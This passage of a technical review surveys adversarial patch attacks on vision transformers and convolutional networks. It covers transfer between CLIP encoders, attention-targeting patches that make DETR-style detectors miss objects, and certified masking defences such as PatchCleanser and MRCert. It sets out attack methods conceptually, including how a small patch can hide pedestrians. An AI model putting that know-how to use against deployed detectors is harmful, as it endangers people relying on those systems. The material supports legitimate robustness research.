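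*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, using infrared images. It optimises a universal patch on one of four CLIP-type encoders and applies it unchanged to the others. Patches optimised on OpenAI's CLIP had average success rates of 31% to 51%, depending on the setting, compared with 13% to 28% for patches from Meta's version. Both encoders are ViT-L/14 models, so the difference probably came from training. Faint changes to the whole image can transfer more widely, and *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) introduces universal ones designed to work across CLIP models, datasets and tasks.

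These patch studies use only transformer encoders, so they show that patches can transfer between related transformers but not whether they transfer to a CNN. CLIP also comes in convolutional versions, so researchers could make a patch on a convolutional CLIP, test it on a transformer version trained on the same images and captions, and then do the reverse. This would separate the effect of architecture from that of shared training. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published that test.

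## Object detectors built on transformers and on convolutions

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. An attacker usually wants the detector to miss something, such as a pedestrian. Detectors mix transformers and convolutions more than classifiers do, because many detectors described as transformers begin with a CNN such as ResNet-50.

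### How detectors find objects

In most detectors, a network called the backbone first turns the image into a feature map. YOLO, a family of mostly convolutional detectors, then predicts all its boxes in a single pass. The early version that *DPatch* (2018) attacked divides the image into a 7×7 grid by default and predicts boxes for each cell. Many versions also give each box an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so most versions finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

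Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A small convolutional network scores thousands of preset boxes, called anchors, and passes on the most promising ones as proposals. A second network classifies the features inside each proposal and adjusts its edges. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicate detections.

DETR, the first well-known transformer detector, also starts with a convolutional backbone, usually a ResNet. Each position in the backbone's final feature map becomes a token. An encoder updates these tokens with global self-attention, and a decoder uses 100 learned vectors, called object queries, to extract information from the encoder's output through cross-attention. Each query produces either one box or the label "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one query and trains the remaining queries to predict "no object", so DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

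To hide an object from YOLO or Faster R-CNN, an attacker must push the score of every candidate box around it below the detection threshold. A patch on the object can do this locally, because it changes the features the detector uses to score those boxes. In DETR, a patch also changes nearby backbone features, but the encoder can then spread its influence to tokens anywhere in the image. The object queries attend to those tokens, so a patch in one corner can hide an object in the opposite corner.

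DETR's larger number of tokens offers little protection. An image 800 pixels on its shorter side gives at least 625 tokens. With 625, a patched token needs a score lead of about 6.4 to receive half of the attention, only slightly more than the 5.3 it needs in a ViT.

### Attention-Fool on DETR

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four DETR models on 100 images from COCO, using the score-based attention loss they had developed for classifiers. They centred the patch on pixel (80, 80), near the top-left corner, and optimised it for 1,000 steps per image. The attack directed the first encoder layer's attention to a single token whose receptive field was centred on the patch. It also pushed the detector's predictions towards the background class, so that objects would go undetected.

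Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds and correctly labels objects, averaged over classes and several box-overlap thresholds. The table gives mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100, under attack by a 64×64 patch, which covers at most 0.64% of the image. R50 and R101 are the ResNet backbones with 50 and 101 layers, and DC5 models have a feature map with twice the resolution.

| Attack loss | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
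|---|---|---|---|---|
| no patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| predictions only | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| predictions and first-layer attention | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
| first-layer attention only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |

On the R101 model, attacking attention alone was as effective as the combined attack, even though the attention-only loss ignores the detector's predictions. The attention-only loss beat the prediction loss on all four models with a 64×64 patch, but not always with smaller ones. With a 48×48 patch on R50, each loss alone left a score of about 42, while the combined attack left 34.88.

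Lovisotto and colleagues ignored any box with more than half of its area under the patch. This rule can only exclude boxes smaller than 8,192 pixels (about 90×90), so larger objects beside the patch still counted, and some of the damage may be local. But local damage can't explain the R101 result, because the detector lost almost every object in the image.

The convolutional backbone could also have spread the patch's influence widely. A token from ResNet-50 has a theoretical receptive field 483 pixels wide, so the patch could affect about a fifth of a 25×25 token grid before the encoder runs. ResNet-101 has 17 more 3×3 layers in its third stage, each adding 32 pixels, so its receptive field is 1,027 pixels wide and the patch could affect more than half of the grid.

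To measure how much of the damage came through the targeted token, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced it with the same token from the clean image, keeping the other patched features. Under the combined attack, mAP rose from 2.07 to 48.85 on R101 and from 21.03 to 51.85 on R50. With the patches optimised only on the predictions, the same replacement raised mAP by 1.6 points on R101 and 4.1 on R50, so those patches worked mainly through other tokens. The test is strong evidence that an attack through one token can disable DETR. It doesn't separate the effect of attention weights from that of values, because the replacement appears to restore the token's whole content.

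The study includes no convolutional detector, so it can't show that DETR is weaker than YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Patches can also affect convolutional detectors from a distance. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee, 2019) reports a patch that suppresses nearly all of YOLOv3's detections without touching any of the objects. The two attacks used different settings, so their results don't show which detector needs the larger patch.

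### Why sparse attention needs a different attack

Global attention is expensive when an image has thousands of tokens, and many later detectors replace it with deformable attention. In this version, each query predicts a few positions to read from, often four, and the weight to give each one:

output for query q = Σ A(q, k) · x(p(q) + Δp(q, k))

where p(q) is the query's reference point, Δp(q, k) is the offset to its k-th reading position, x is the feature map and A(q, k) is the weight. The sum runs over the few positions k. A real layer repeats this for several heads.

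The model computes both the offsets and the weights from the query alone. Because it never compares queries with keys, an attacker can't attract attention by making the patched token's key resemble the queries. Even a very conspicuous token has no influence on a query that doesn't sample its position.

*Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacks the reading positions, called pointers in the paper. One loss is the squared distance between the pointers and a target location, so reducing it moves the pointers towards the target. A second loss raises the weights on those pointers. In the collaborative attack, a source patch redirects the pointers to a target patch, whose pattern makes the detector fail. In a physical attack, one patch could be on a T-shirt and the other on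 a bag left in the scene.

Patches against Deformable DETR were optimised on 360 COCO frames and tested on 40 others. The collaborative attack reduced average precision to 0%, as did a standalone patch that attracted pointers to itself while raising the detector's loss. The patches covered less than 0.4% of a 768×768 image. An attack based on Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool did little damage even with larger patches.

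A source patch can redirect a query only if it has already influenced that query's features, through the backbone or an earlier attention layer. This may be why adding source patches helped, and why evenly spaced patches worked better than randomly placed ones. Alam and colleagues attribute the benefit of even spacing to equal access to the patches across the image.

The study also tested attacks on MVDeTr, which combines seven camera views of the same scene. Patches covering about 0.1% of the total view area reduced its detection accuracy to 0%, and attacks worked even when the source and target patches were in different views. Deformable attention thus stops one type of attack but does not make a detector safe from patches. The study does not include a convolutional detector either.

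### The same attack on both kinds of detector

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, optimised ten patches against each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. The detectors were YOLO models of several generations and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. They optimised each patch to lower the detector's highest score, while varying the patch's size, colour, perspective and angle. They placed each patch at the centre of a person, with a side three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

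RT-DETR resisted patches made on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better than other detectors did, but the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most robust overall. Patches made on RT-DETR transferred poorly, as did patches made on YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models, so poor transfer isn't specific to transformers. Bayer and colleagues present these results as colour maps, which makes the size of the differences hard to judge.

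Patches optimised on RT-DETR also damaged it less than patches optimised on most other detectors did. An attacker with a model's weights should be able to do at least as well as one without them, so the optimisation probably failed to find strong patches for RT-DETR. The loss used only class scores, with no term for attention. RT-DETR's apparent robustness may therefore be partly due to a weak attack, as happened with DeiT-Base in early classification tests.

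Transformer detectors have also resisted black-box attacks better than convolutional ones. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) tested several such attacks on YOLO models, SSD (another convolutional detector) and a DETR model, and found the DETR model the most resilient to every attack. The paper's own attack still lowered the DETR model's average precision by 24.9 points more than the next-best black-box attack did.

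PatchBandit, the black-box attack from 2026, likewise succeeded less often against YOLOS than against YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. YOLOS is a useful case because it is a plain ViT with added detection tokens and no convolutional backbone. PatchBandit improves a patch by making random changes and measuring their effect on the detector's scores. According to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, it also learns which positions work and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls, so its success rates don't compare patches of one fixed size. With a limited number of queries, it may also be less able than a gradient-based attack to find the pattern that captures attention.

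*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader comparison by testing every detector on the same scenes, created in the driving simulator CARLA, where weather, lighting and camera angle can be controlled. It covers 23 attacks on people, vehicles and traffic signs, and 48 detectors, 40 listed as convolutional and eight as transformers. Because it uses finished patterns from earlier attacks, it measures only how well those patterns transfer to each detector.

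### Transfer between detectors

Patches don't always transfer well even between two convolutional designs. *DePatch* (2024) reports strong transfer within the YOLO series and within the R-CNN series, but weaker transfer between the two. It suggests that R-CNN detectors are harder to evade because they produce many more candidate boxes, each of which is another chance to find the object. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. Transfer between these designs thus depends at least partly on how the attacker makes the patch.

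Patches can also transfer between transformer detectors. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) introduces LQA, which makes a patch using DETR and applies it unchanged to five later detectors with modified attention, including Deformable DETR. The patch sits on the person and measures 0.13 times the height of the person's box. LQA increases the patch's attention scores only with tokens inside that box, because object and background tokens differ too much for one pattern to score highly with all of them. It also weakens the part of the decoder's output that comes from the object queries themselves, which the patch can't change directly.

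On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, a basic patch that only raised the background score lowered average precision by 30.1 points across the detectors. Adapting Patch-Fool's attention loss added 4.7 points to that drop, and LQA added 27.6. On COCO images of people, LQA's advantage over the basic patch was only 10.3 points. Attracting attention from nearby tokens therefore seems to transfer better than attracting it from the whole image, although DETR's global attention allows both. The study did not test the patches on any convolutional detectors.

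Most of the evidence on whether attacks transfer from DETR to convolutional detectors comes from faint changes to the whole image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that such changes transferred among DETR variants but had limited effect on Faster R-CNN. Its own attack uses losses from DETR's intermediate decoder layers, which Faster R-CNN doesn't have, so it was unlikely to transfer well.

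*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks also transferred incompletely from convolutional detectors to transformer detectors. Three whole-image attacks developed for convolutional detectors lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to between 24.7 and 28.6, but lowered that of DINO with a Swin-L backbone only from 56.8 to about 50. This DINO is a detector with deformable attention, unrelated to the self-supervised DINO models. DETR may have lost more because perturbations developed on one CNN also disturb its CNN backbone, but the two detectors also differ in size and type of attention.

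### Do detectors repeat the findings on classifiers?

Detectors show part of the pattern seen in classifiers. Transformer detectors often look more robust when the attacker has no gradients or uses a patch from another model, but DETR's performance collapses when the attack targets its attention. In classification, Gu's and Fu's groups also showed that small CNNs withstood a one-token patch better than transformers of similar size. None of these detector studies includes the equivalent test, in which a transformer and a convolutional detector are attacked with equally strong white-box patches in the same place.

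The attention term also mattered more in DETR than in classifiers. Adding it lowered the R101 model's mAP by almost 30 points, but lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy by less than four points when the attack already used momentum. The detector attack may have had more room for improvement because its patch was far from most of the objects.

Shared backbones complicate any comparison between transformer and convolutional detectors. DETR and Faster R-CNN can both use ResNet-50, so that a patch affects the same kind of features in both and the detectors differ only in how they use them. A YOLO-style or R-CNN detector can also have a transformer backbone, and Lian and colleagues note that a detector's category can change with its version and backbone. Attacking DETR and Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet-50 backbone would show whether DETR's transformer encoder adds a weakness. The test would need patches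 both on and away from objects, because convolution alone may be enough for a patch to hide the object it covers.

In the classification tests, a patch could cover a whole token. A small patch can't do this in DETR, because each token summarises a broad area of the image and these areas overlap. However, in the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, a patch at the centre of a token's receptive field was enough to make that token collect attention.

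The best evidence on backbones again comes from attacks that make faint changes to the whole image. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked DINO detectors that differ mainly in their backbone, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Their attack flattens the attention weights of tokens on detected objects, so that each query gives equal weight to all the positions it reads. The table also shows results for AFOG, an earlier attack from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) that was designed to work on both transformer and convolutional detectors.

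| DINO backbone | Kind | Clean mAP | Under AFOG | Under attention flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| EVA | transformer | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

The ConvNeXt and Swin-L detectors are almost the same size, at 219 and 217 million parameters, and they ended within a point of each other under attention flattening. Changing the backbone from a CNN to a transformer therefore made little difference under this attack. EVA kept the most, but it has more than a billion parameters.

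Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention. Random noise of the same strength barely affected the detectors, which rules out a general sensitivity to noise. But the attack can change attention only by changing the backbone's features, which also supply the content the detector uses. Some of the collapse may therefore come from damaged features that would cause errors in a convolutional detector too.

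## Defences that mask parts of the image, with proofs

Even if transformers are easier to fool with a small patch, they may be easier to defend, because they cope well when a defender hides parts of the image. If the hidden part covers the whole patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the model gives the same answer for both. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can classify many copies of the image, each with a different part hidden, and compare the answers. With the right rule for comparing them, the defender can prove for some images that no patch up to a given size changes the final answer.

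### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi introduced one such rule, derandomised smoothing, in 2020. The defender blacks out everything except a vertical strip s pixels wide and uses the model to classify what is left. The defender repeats this for every starting column, and a strip that runs past the right edge continues at the left, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips. The model's prediction for each strip counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes is the answer.

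Only strips that overlap the patch can change their vote. Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and fills columns c to c+m−1. A strip that starts at column i fills columns i to i+s−1, so it overlaps the patch when i is between c−s+1 and c+m−1. The number of strips the patch touches is therefore

Δ = m + s − 1

At worst, the attacker controls all Δ votes and moves each of them from the leading class to the runner-up. The leader loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. If n₁ and n₂ are the two classes' votes on the clean image, no patch of this width can change the answer as long as

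n₁ − n₂ > 2Δ

With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 50, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. The leading class needs at least 163 of the 224 votes if all the others go to one rival, but 102 can be enough if the others are scattered over many classes. The model must therefore recognise the object from roughly half to three-quarters of the strips, each showing about 8% of the image.

### Strips on transformers and on CNNs

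*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced Levine and Feizi's CNNs with transformers, which can leave out the black tokens, whereas a CNN has to process the black pixels too. A 19-pixel strip touches two or three columns of the token grid, depending on where it starts, and each column has 14 tokens, so the transformer needs only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. It adds the position vectors before dropping the black tokens, so the remaining tokens still carry their place in the image. With 28 tokens, it computes about 2% as many attention weights as with 196.

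Salman and colleagues fine-tuned three pairs of models on 19-pixel-wide strips of ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy without an attack, certified accuracy against a 32×32 patch (2% of the image), and the time to classify 1,024 images.

| Model | Clean, undefended | Clean, with strips | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 |
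| ViT-small | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-Base | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |

The transformer has the higher certified accuracy in every pair, by 3, 13 and 10 points, and it is 6 to 22 times as fast. ViT-Base also did much better than the best earlier defence for CNNs, which certified 26.0% of images against a patch of this size, with 54.6% clean accuracy. That defence used a network with small receptive fields so that a patch could corrupt only a few features.

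The speed advantage comes from the architecture, but the gap in certified accuracy depends partly on training. When Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, while ViT-small gained only 1.3 points from wider strips. That left ResNet-50 about six points behind ViT-small instead of 13. The transformers also started from DeiT's weights and the ResNets from a software library's standard weights, so the two families had been pretrained with different augmentation, a difference that had mattered a great deal in Bai and colleagues' test. ResNet-50 certified fewer images than the smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that the training didn't suit it. On CIFAR-10, with a 4×4 patch on 32×32 images, ViT-small's lead over ResNet-50 was only about five points (63.8% versus 59.0%).

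Dropping the black tokens hardly changed the transformers' accuracy on strips, so their higher certified accuracy must come from how they handle mostly black images. Dropping the tokens only makes the transformers faster.

Widening the strips to 37 pixels at test time raised ViT-Base's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% and left its certified accuracy at 38.2%. A patch then touches 68 strips, so the winning class's lead must exceed 136 votes, but the model classifies more of the wider strips correctly. Using only every tenth strip cut ViT-Base's time from 31.5 seconds to 3.2, which is about five times that of an undefended ResNet-50, and lowered certified accuracy by 1.4 points. Square blocks gave up to five points less certified accuracy than strips, even with the best settings that Salman and colleagues found.

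Later voting defences for transformers have improved on these figures only slightly. For the same 32-pixel patch, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists 41.4% certified and 70.8% clean accuracy for ViP (2022), and 41.2% certified and 71.4% clean accuracy for VOT (2024). According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), ViP, ECViT and the smoothed transformers of Salman and colleagues showed that transformers have better certified robustness than CNNs.

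### Two rounds of masks

Voting over strips lowers clean accuracy so much because each vote is based on less than a tenth of the image. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, hides only a small area at a time.

The defender first chooses a set of square masks so that any patch of the assumed size fits entirely inside at least one of them. For a 32-pixel patch, the default is six mask positions along each side of the image, 33 pixels apart except for the last, which sits against the edge. Each mask is 64 pixels wide, so the one starting at column 0 covers every patch that starts between columns 0 and 32, and the next covers patches that start from column 33. This gives 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

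In the first round, the model classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the predictions agree, the defender outputs that prediction. Otherwise, the defender takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, one at a time, and classifies the image again with that mask plus each mask in the set in turn. If the prediction never changes, the defender outputs it. If it changes, the defender rejects the mask and tries the next. If no minority prediction passes this test, the defender outputs the majority prediction.

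One round of masking isn't enough, because the attacker may control the model's prediction on every copy in which the patch is still visible. The correct answer could then have one vote against 35, and the defender couldn't tell which to trust.

The proof assumes only that the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch of the assumed size anywhere. The procedure could output a wrong answer in three ways, and the assumption rules out each of them:

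- All first-round answers agree on a wrong class. This can't happen, because one mask hides the whole patch, and the model classifies that copy correctly.
- A wrong minority answer survives the second round. One of the second masks hides the patch, which leaves the clean image under two masks. The model classifies that correctly, so the answer changes and the defender rejects it.
- The defender falls back on a wrong majority. The mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer, which is then a minority answer. Every second mask leaves it correct, so the defender would have accepted it before reaching the majority.

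The defender can therefore certify an image without simulating an attack, by checking 666 masked copies of the clean image, one for each of the 630 pairs of different masks and each of the 36 single masks.

The method works on any classifier, so Xiang and colleagues applied it to three kinds of network. They fine-tuned each with the same augmentation, which blacks out two 128-pixel squares in every training image. The table gives their ImageNet results. ResMLP, like MLP-Mixer, cuts the image into tokens but has no attention.

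| Model | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |

(The defended clean accuracy is for the 2% patch and varies by at most 0.3 points with patch size.)

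The transformer leads by eight to nine points, and its higher clean accuracy explains only part of that lead. Against the 2% patch, the defence certified 74% of the images that the defended ViT classified correctly, compared with 65% for the ResNet. The ViT is also more than three times the size of a 50-layer ResNet, and the comparison includes no CNN of its size. ResNet and ResMLP scored about the same, so the absence of convolution doesn't by itself make a network easier to certify.

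Switching from strips to masks helps the CNN far more than the transformer. ResNet-50 certified 18% to 27% of images with strips, and a similar network certified 53% with masks. A CNN classifies mostly black images poorly, but it does fairly well on images with two black squares. Leaving out hidden tokens also saves less computation with masks, since two masks hide at most 16% of the image and the transformer must still process most of its tokens.

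*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps PatchCleanser's procedure but changes how the classifier is trained, so that it makes fewer mistakes on masked images. The gain is modest, and the best result for a transformer trained this way appears to be 64.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 82.4% clean accuracy.

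### Detecting a patch without recovering the answer

PatchCleanser and the strip vote provide certified recovery, which guarantees the correct answer. Certified detection guarantees only that the system gives the correct answer or raises an alarm, and one round of masks is enough to provide it. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every mask, then any patch that changes the answer on the full image causes a disagreement, because the model still gives the correct answer under the mask that hides the patch.

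Minority Reports, a detection defence from 2020, works on this principle. Xiang and colleagues ran it with the same ViT and masks as PatchCleanser, and it reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, but that setting lowered its accuracy on clean images. When they adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's 84% clean accuracy, its certified accuracy was about 60%, similar to PatchCleanser's, even though its guarantee is weaker.

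PatchVeto (2021) adapts detection to transformers. It blocks attention to some of the tokens in each run of the model instead of painting over pixels, so it can use a pre-trained ViT without further training. ViP uses one transformer for both detection and recovery.

An attacker who can't change the model's prediction can still trigger the alarm on every image. That may be acceptable if a person can step in, but Xiang and colleagues give the example of a fully autonomous car, which has no driver to take over. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* similarly criticises detection for triggering its fallback too often.

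### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figures, with 75.5% certified accuracy for a ViT and 69.8% for a ResNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. It uses one round of masks instead of two, and each possible patch lies inside at least k masks, usually six. If the predictions on the masked copies disagree and one class has exactly k votes, the defence outputs that class. Otherwise, it outputs the majority class.

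*CertMask* proves that its masks cover every patch k times, but not that its voting rule gives the correct answer when the attacker controls the remaining copies. The rule can fail. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the correct class. If the attacker leaves one more copy correct and makes all the others agree on a wrong class, the correct class gets seven votes and the rule falls back on the majority, which is wrong. The ViT's 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% reached by Minority Reports, whose guarantee needs only single masks. Lyu and colleagues may therefore have measured something nearer to certified detection than to certified recovery. Their figure shouldn't be ranked above PatchCleanser's without a proof for the voting rule.

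The method does not clearly need less computation than PatchCleanser. It uses many more masks, though its computation grows in proportion to their number, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square. By the formula in the paper, covering every 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 1,176 masked copies of the image. PatchCleanser needs 36 when its first-round predictions all agree.

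Another weakness of PatchCleanser is that its certificate applies to a clean image with a known label, so it describes how the system will perform on average. In deployment, an image may already contain a patch, and the user wants to know whether the answer for that particular image is safe. Zhou and colleagues address this weakness and prove that the standard masking test can never certify a patched image once the patch has changed the model's answer. The test requires all answers to match, but the mask that hides the patch restores the correct class, which differs from the answer on the full image.

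An image that may already contain a patch can still be certified. One possible further patch would restore the clean pixels, so if no further patch can change the system's answer, that answer must match the one it would give on the clean image. MRCert gets this guarantee by using up to four masks at once. If the model's answer on a clean image holds under every combination of four masks, the image is certain to get a certificate both with and without a patch.

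The table compares MRCert with two transformer defences on ImageNet. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. The last column gives the share of images that are certified both clean and patched.

| Defence | Patch | Clean | Certified when clean | Certified in both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT (strips) | 16×16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE (masks) | 16×16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
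| MRCert (masks) | 16×16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT (strips) | 32×32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE (masks) | 32×32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert (masks) | 32×32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert's extra guarantee lowers its ordinary certified accuracy against the larger patch by 14 points. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real 32-pixel patches, which reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy to zero. PatchCURE recovered the correct answer on 62.2% of them and MRCert on 49.0%, but PatchCURE could certify none of those answers, whereas MRCert certified 24.8%. MRCert is therefore the better choice only if the user needs to know which answers to rely on.

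As of October 2026, the best proven recovery on ImageNet against a 2% patch appears to be 64.9%, reached by improving a transformer's training. Much of the newer work has focused on speed and stronger kinds of guarantee. The newest comparisons of transformers with CNNs under the same masking defence are still those of Xiang and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues, but Lyu and colleagues measure a property whose proof is incomplete.

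### What the guarantees assume

These proofs hold only for patches up to a stated size. The defender must choose the mask size beforehand, and the guarantee fails if no mask covers the whole patch. Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch area four times the true one, clean accuracy barely changed, although certified accuracy fell gradually. With masks matched to larger patches, a ViT kept 46.1% certified accuracy against a 64×64 patch and 20.5% against a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

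A strip vote doesn't need a patch size in advance, because the lead in votes shows how wide a patch each image can withstand. But even if all 224 strips agree, the lead of 224 exceeds 2(m + 18) only when the patch width m is at most 93 pixels. The patch's height doesn't enter the formula, so the proof fails for a horizontal line 94 pixels long and one pixel thick, which covers 0.2% of the image.

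Masks can cover patches of unusual shapes, but certified accuracy is lower. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles that between them contain every possible rectangle of up to 1% of the image, and used masks for all six. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a square. Two separate patches are harder to defend against than one of the same total area, because the defender must check combinations of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against a single 2% patch. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, neither VOT nor PatchCURE certified any images against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more. A version of PatchCURE built on BagNet, a CNN with small receptive fields, couldn't certify any images against two patches of any size.

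Masking also takes time. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needed 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds and lowered clean accuracy only to 82.7%, but certified accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies in parallel, or checking only some of the frames in a video.

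## Defences that find and suppress the attacked tokens

Certified defences run the model many times to obtain their guarantees. Other defences look for tokens that behave oddly and cap, drop, filter or alter them, usually in a single run of the model and with little loss of accuracy on clean images. They offer no proof, so the only evidence for them is how well they withstand the attacks researchers have tried.

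### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

Most of these defences compute a score s for every token, such as its share of the attention, and act on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold τ. An attacker who knows this can solve

maximise L(f(x′), y) over p, subject to s(k) ≤ τ for every patched token k

The constraint usually makes the patch weaker against the undefended model, but it keeps the attacked tokens looking normal, so the defence no longer detects them. Accuracy measured without such an adaptive attack is an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence.

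Patch attacks often work even when the pixel changes are limited. When Fu and colleagues limited each change to a quarter of the full range, attacking one token still cut DeiT-small's accuracy from 79.5% to 30.8%. Salman and colleagues argued for certification partly because stronger adaptive attacks had already broken several defences that lacked proofs of robustness.

### Limiting what one token can contribute

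*Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (2021), a workshop paper by Mu and Wagner, limits how much any one token can contribute to the others in the attention layer. It predates Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, so it doesn't test this limit against attacks optimized to capture attention. Gu and colleagues' smoothed attention has a similar aim but flattens all the attention weights.

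The simplest way to impose a limit is to cap each attention weight, but if the layer then rescales the weights to sum to 1, an attacker could beat the cap by raising the patch's score further. Suppose a patch token takes half of the attention among 197 tokens, and the layer cuts any weight above 5% down to 5%. After rescaling, the patch's share falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. But if the patch had taken 99% of the attention, leaving 1% for all the other tokens, it would still hold 0.05 / 0.06, or 83%. Removing the suspect token before the softmax avoids this problem, but the defence must then pick the right token.

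### Using attention to find the patch

Many patches work by attracting attention, so high attention scores can help reveal them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, found that adversarial patches are active in only a few layers. Their defence, ARMRO, finds tokens with high attention scores in the middle layers, where patches typically become active, and masks those tokens in the input. They report that it correctly detects more than 95% of patches. This figure doesn't cover patches designed to stay inconspicuous in those layers. Such patches may be feasible, because Attention-Fool worked best when it targeted the first layer in ViT-Base and the eighth in DeiT-Base.

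*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) compares each image with a reconstruction of it. A masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images, hides half of the squares at random and predicts them from the rest, so two passes rebuild the whole image. The target model then processes both versions, and ViTGuard measures the distance between their class-token attention, computed by rollout, and between their class-token vectors. If either distance exceeds its threshold, ViTGuard rejects the image. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detector based on each distance wrongly rejects 1% or 5% of clean images. ViTGuard can't recover the right answer, so an attacker can still force a rejection.

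The table gives detection scores against Patch-Fool for Base ViTs with two token sizes. A score of 1 means the detector rated every attacked image more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.5 is chance. The last column covers a detector that rebuilds the image with a generative network and compares the model's output probabilities for the original and rebuilt images, so it does not need the model's attention weights.

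| Images | Token width | Attention | Class token | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16 | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 32 | 0.931 | 0.885 | 0.967 |

The attention-based detector scored best in most settings, but the generative network came close and scored higher on Tiny-ImageNet with 32-pixel tokens. The near-perfect scores may be partly due to the test images. Sun and colleagues enlarged CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels, which probably makes them smooth, so a noisy token would stand out. Tiny-ImageNet images start at 64 pixels, and the scores there were lower.

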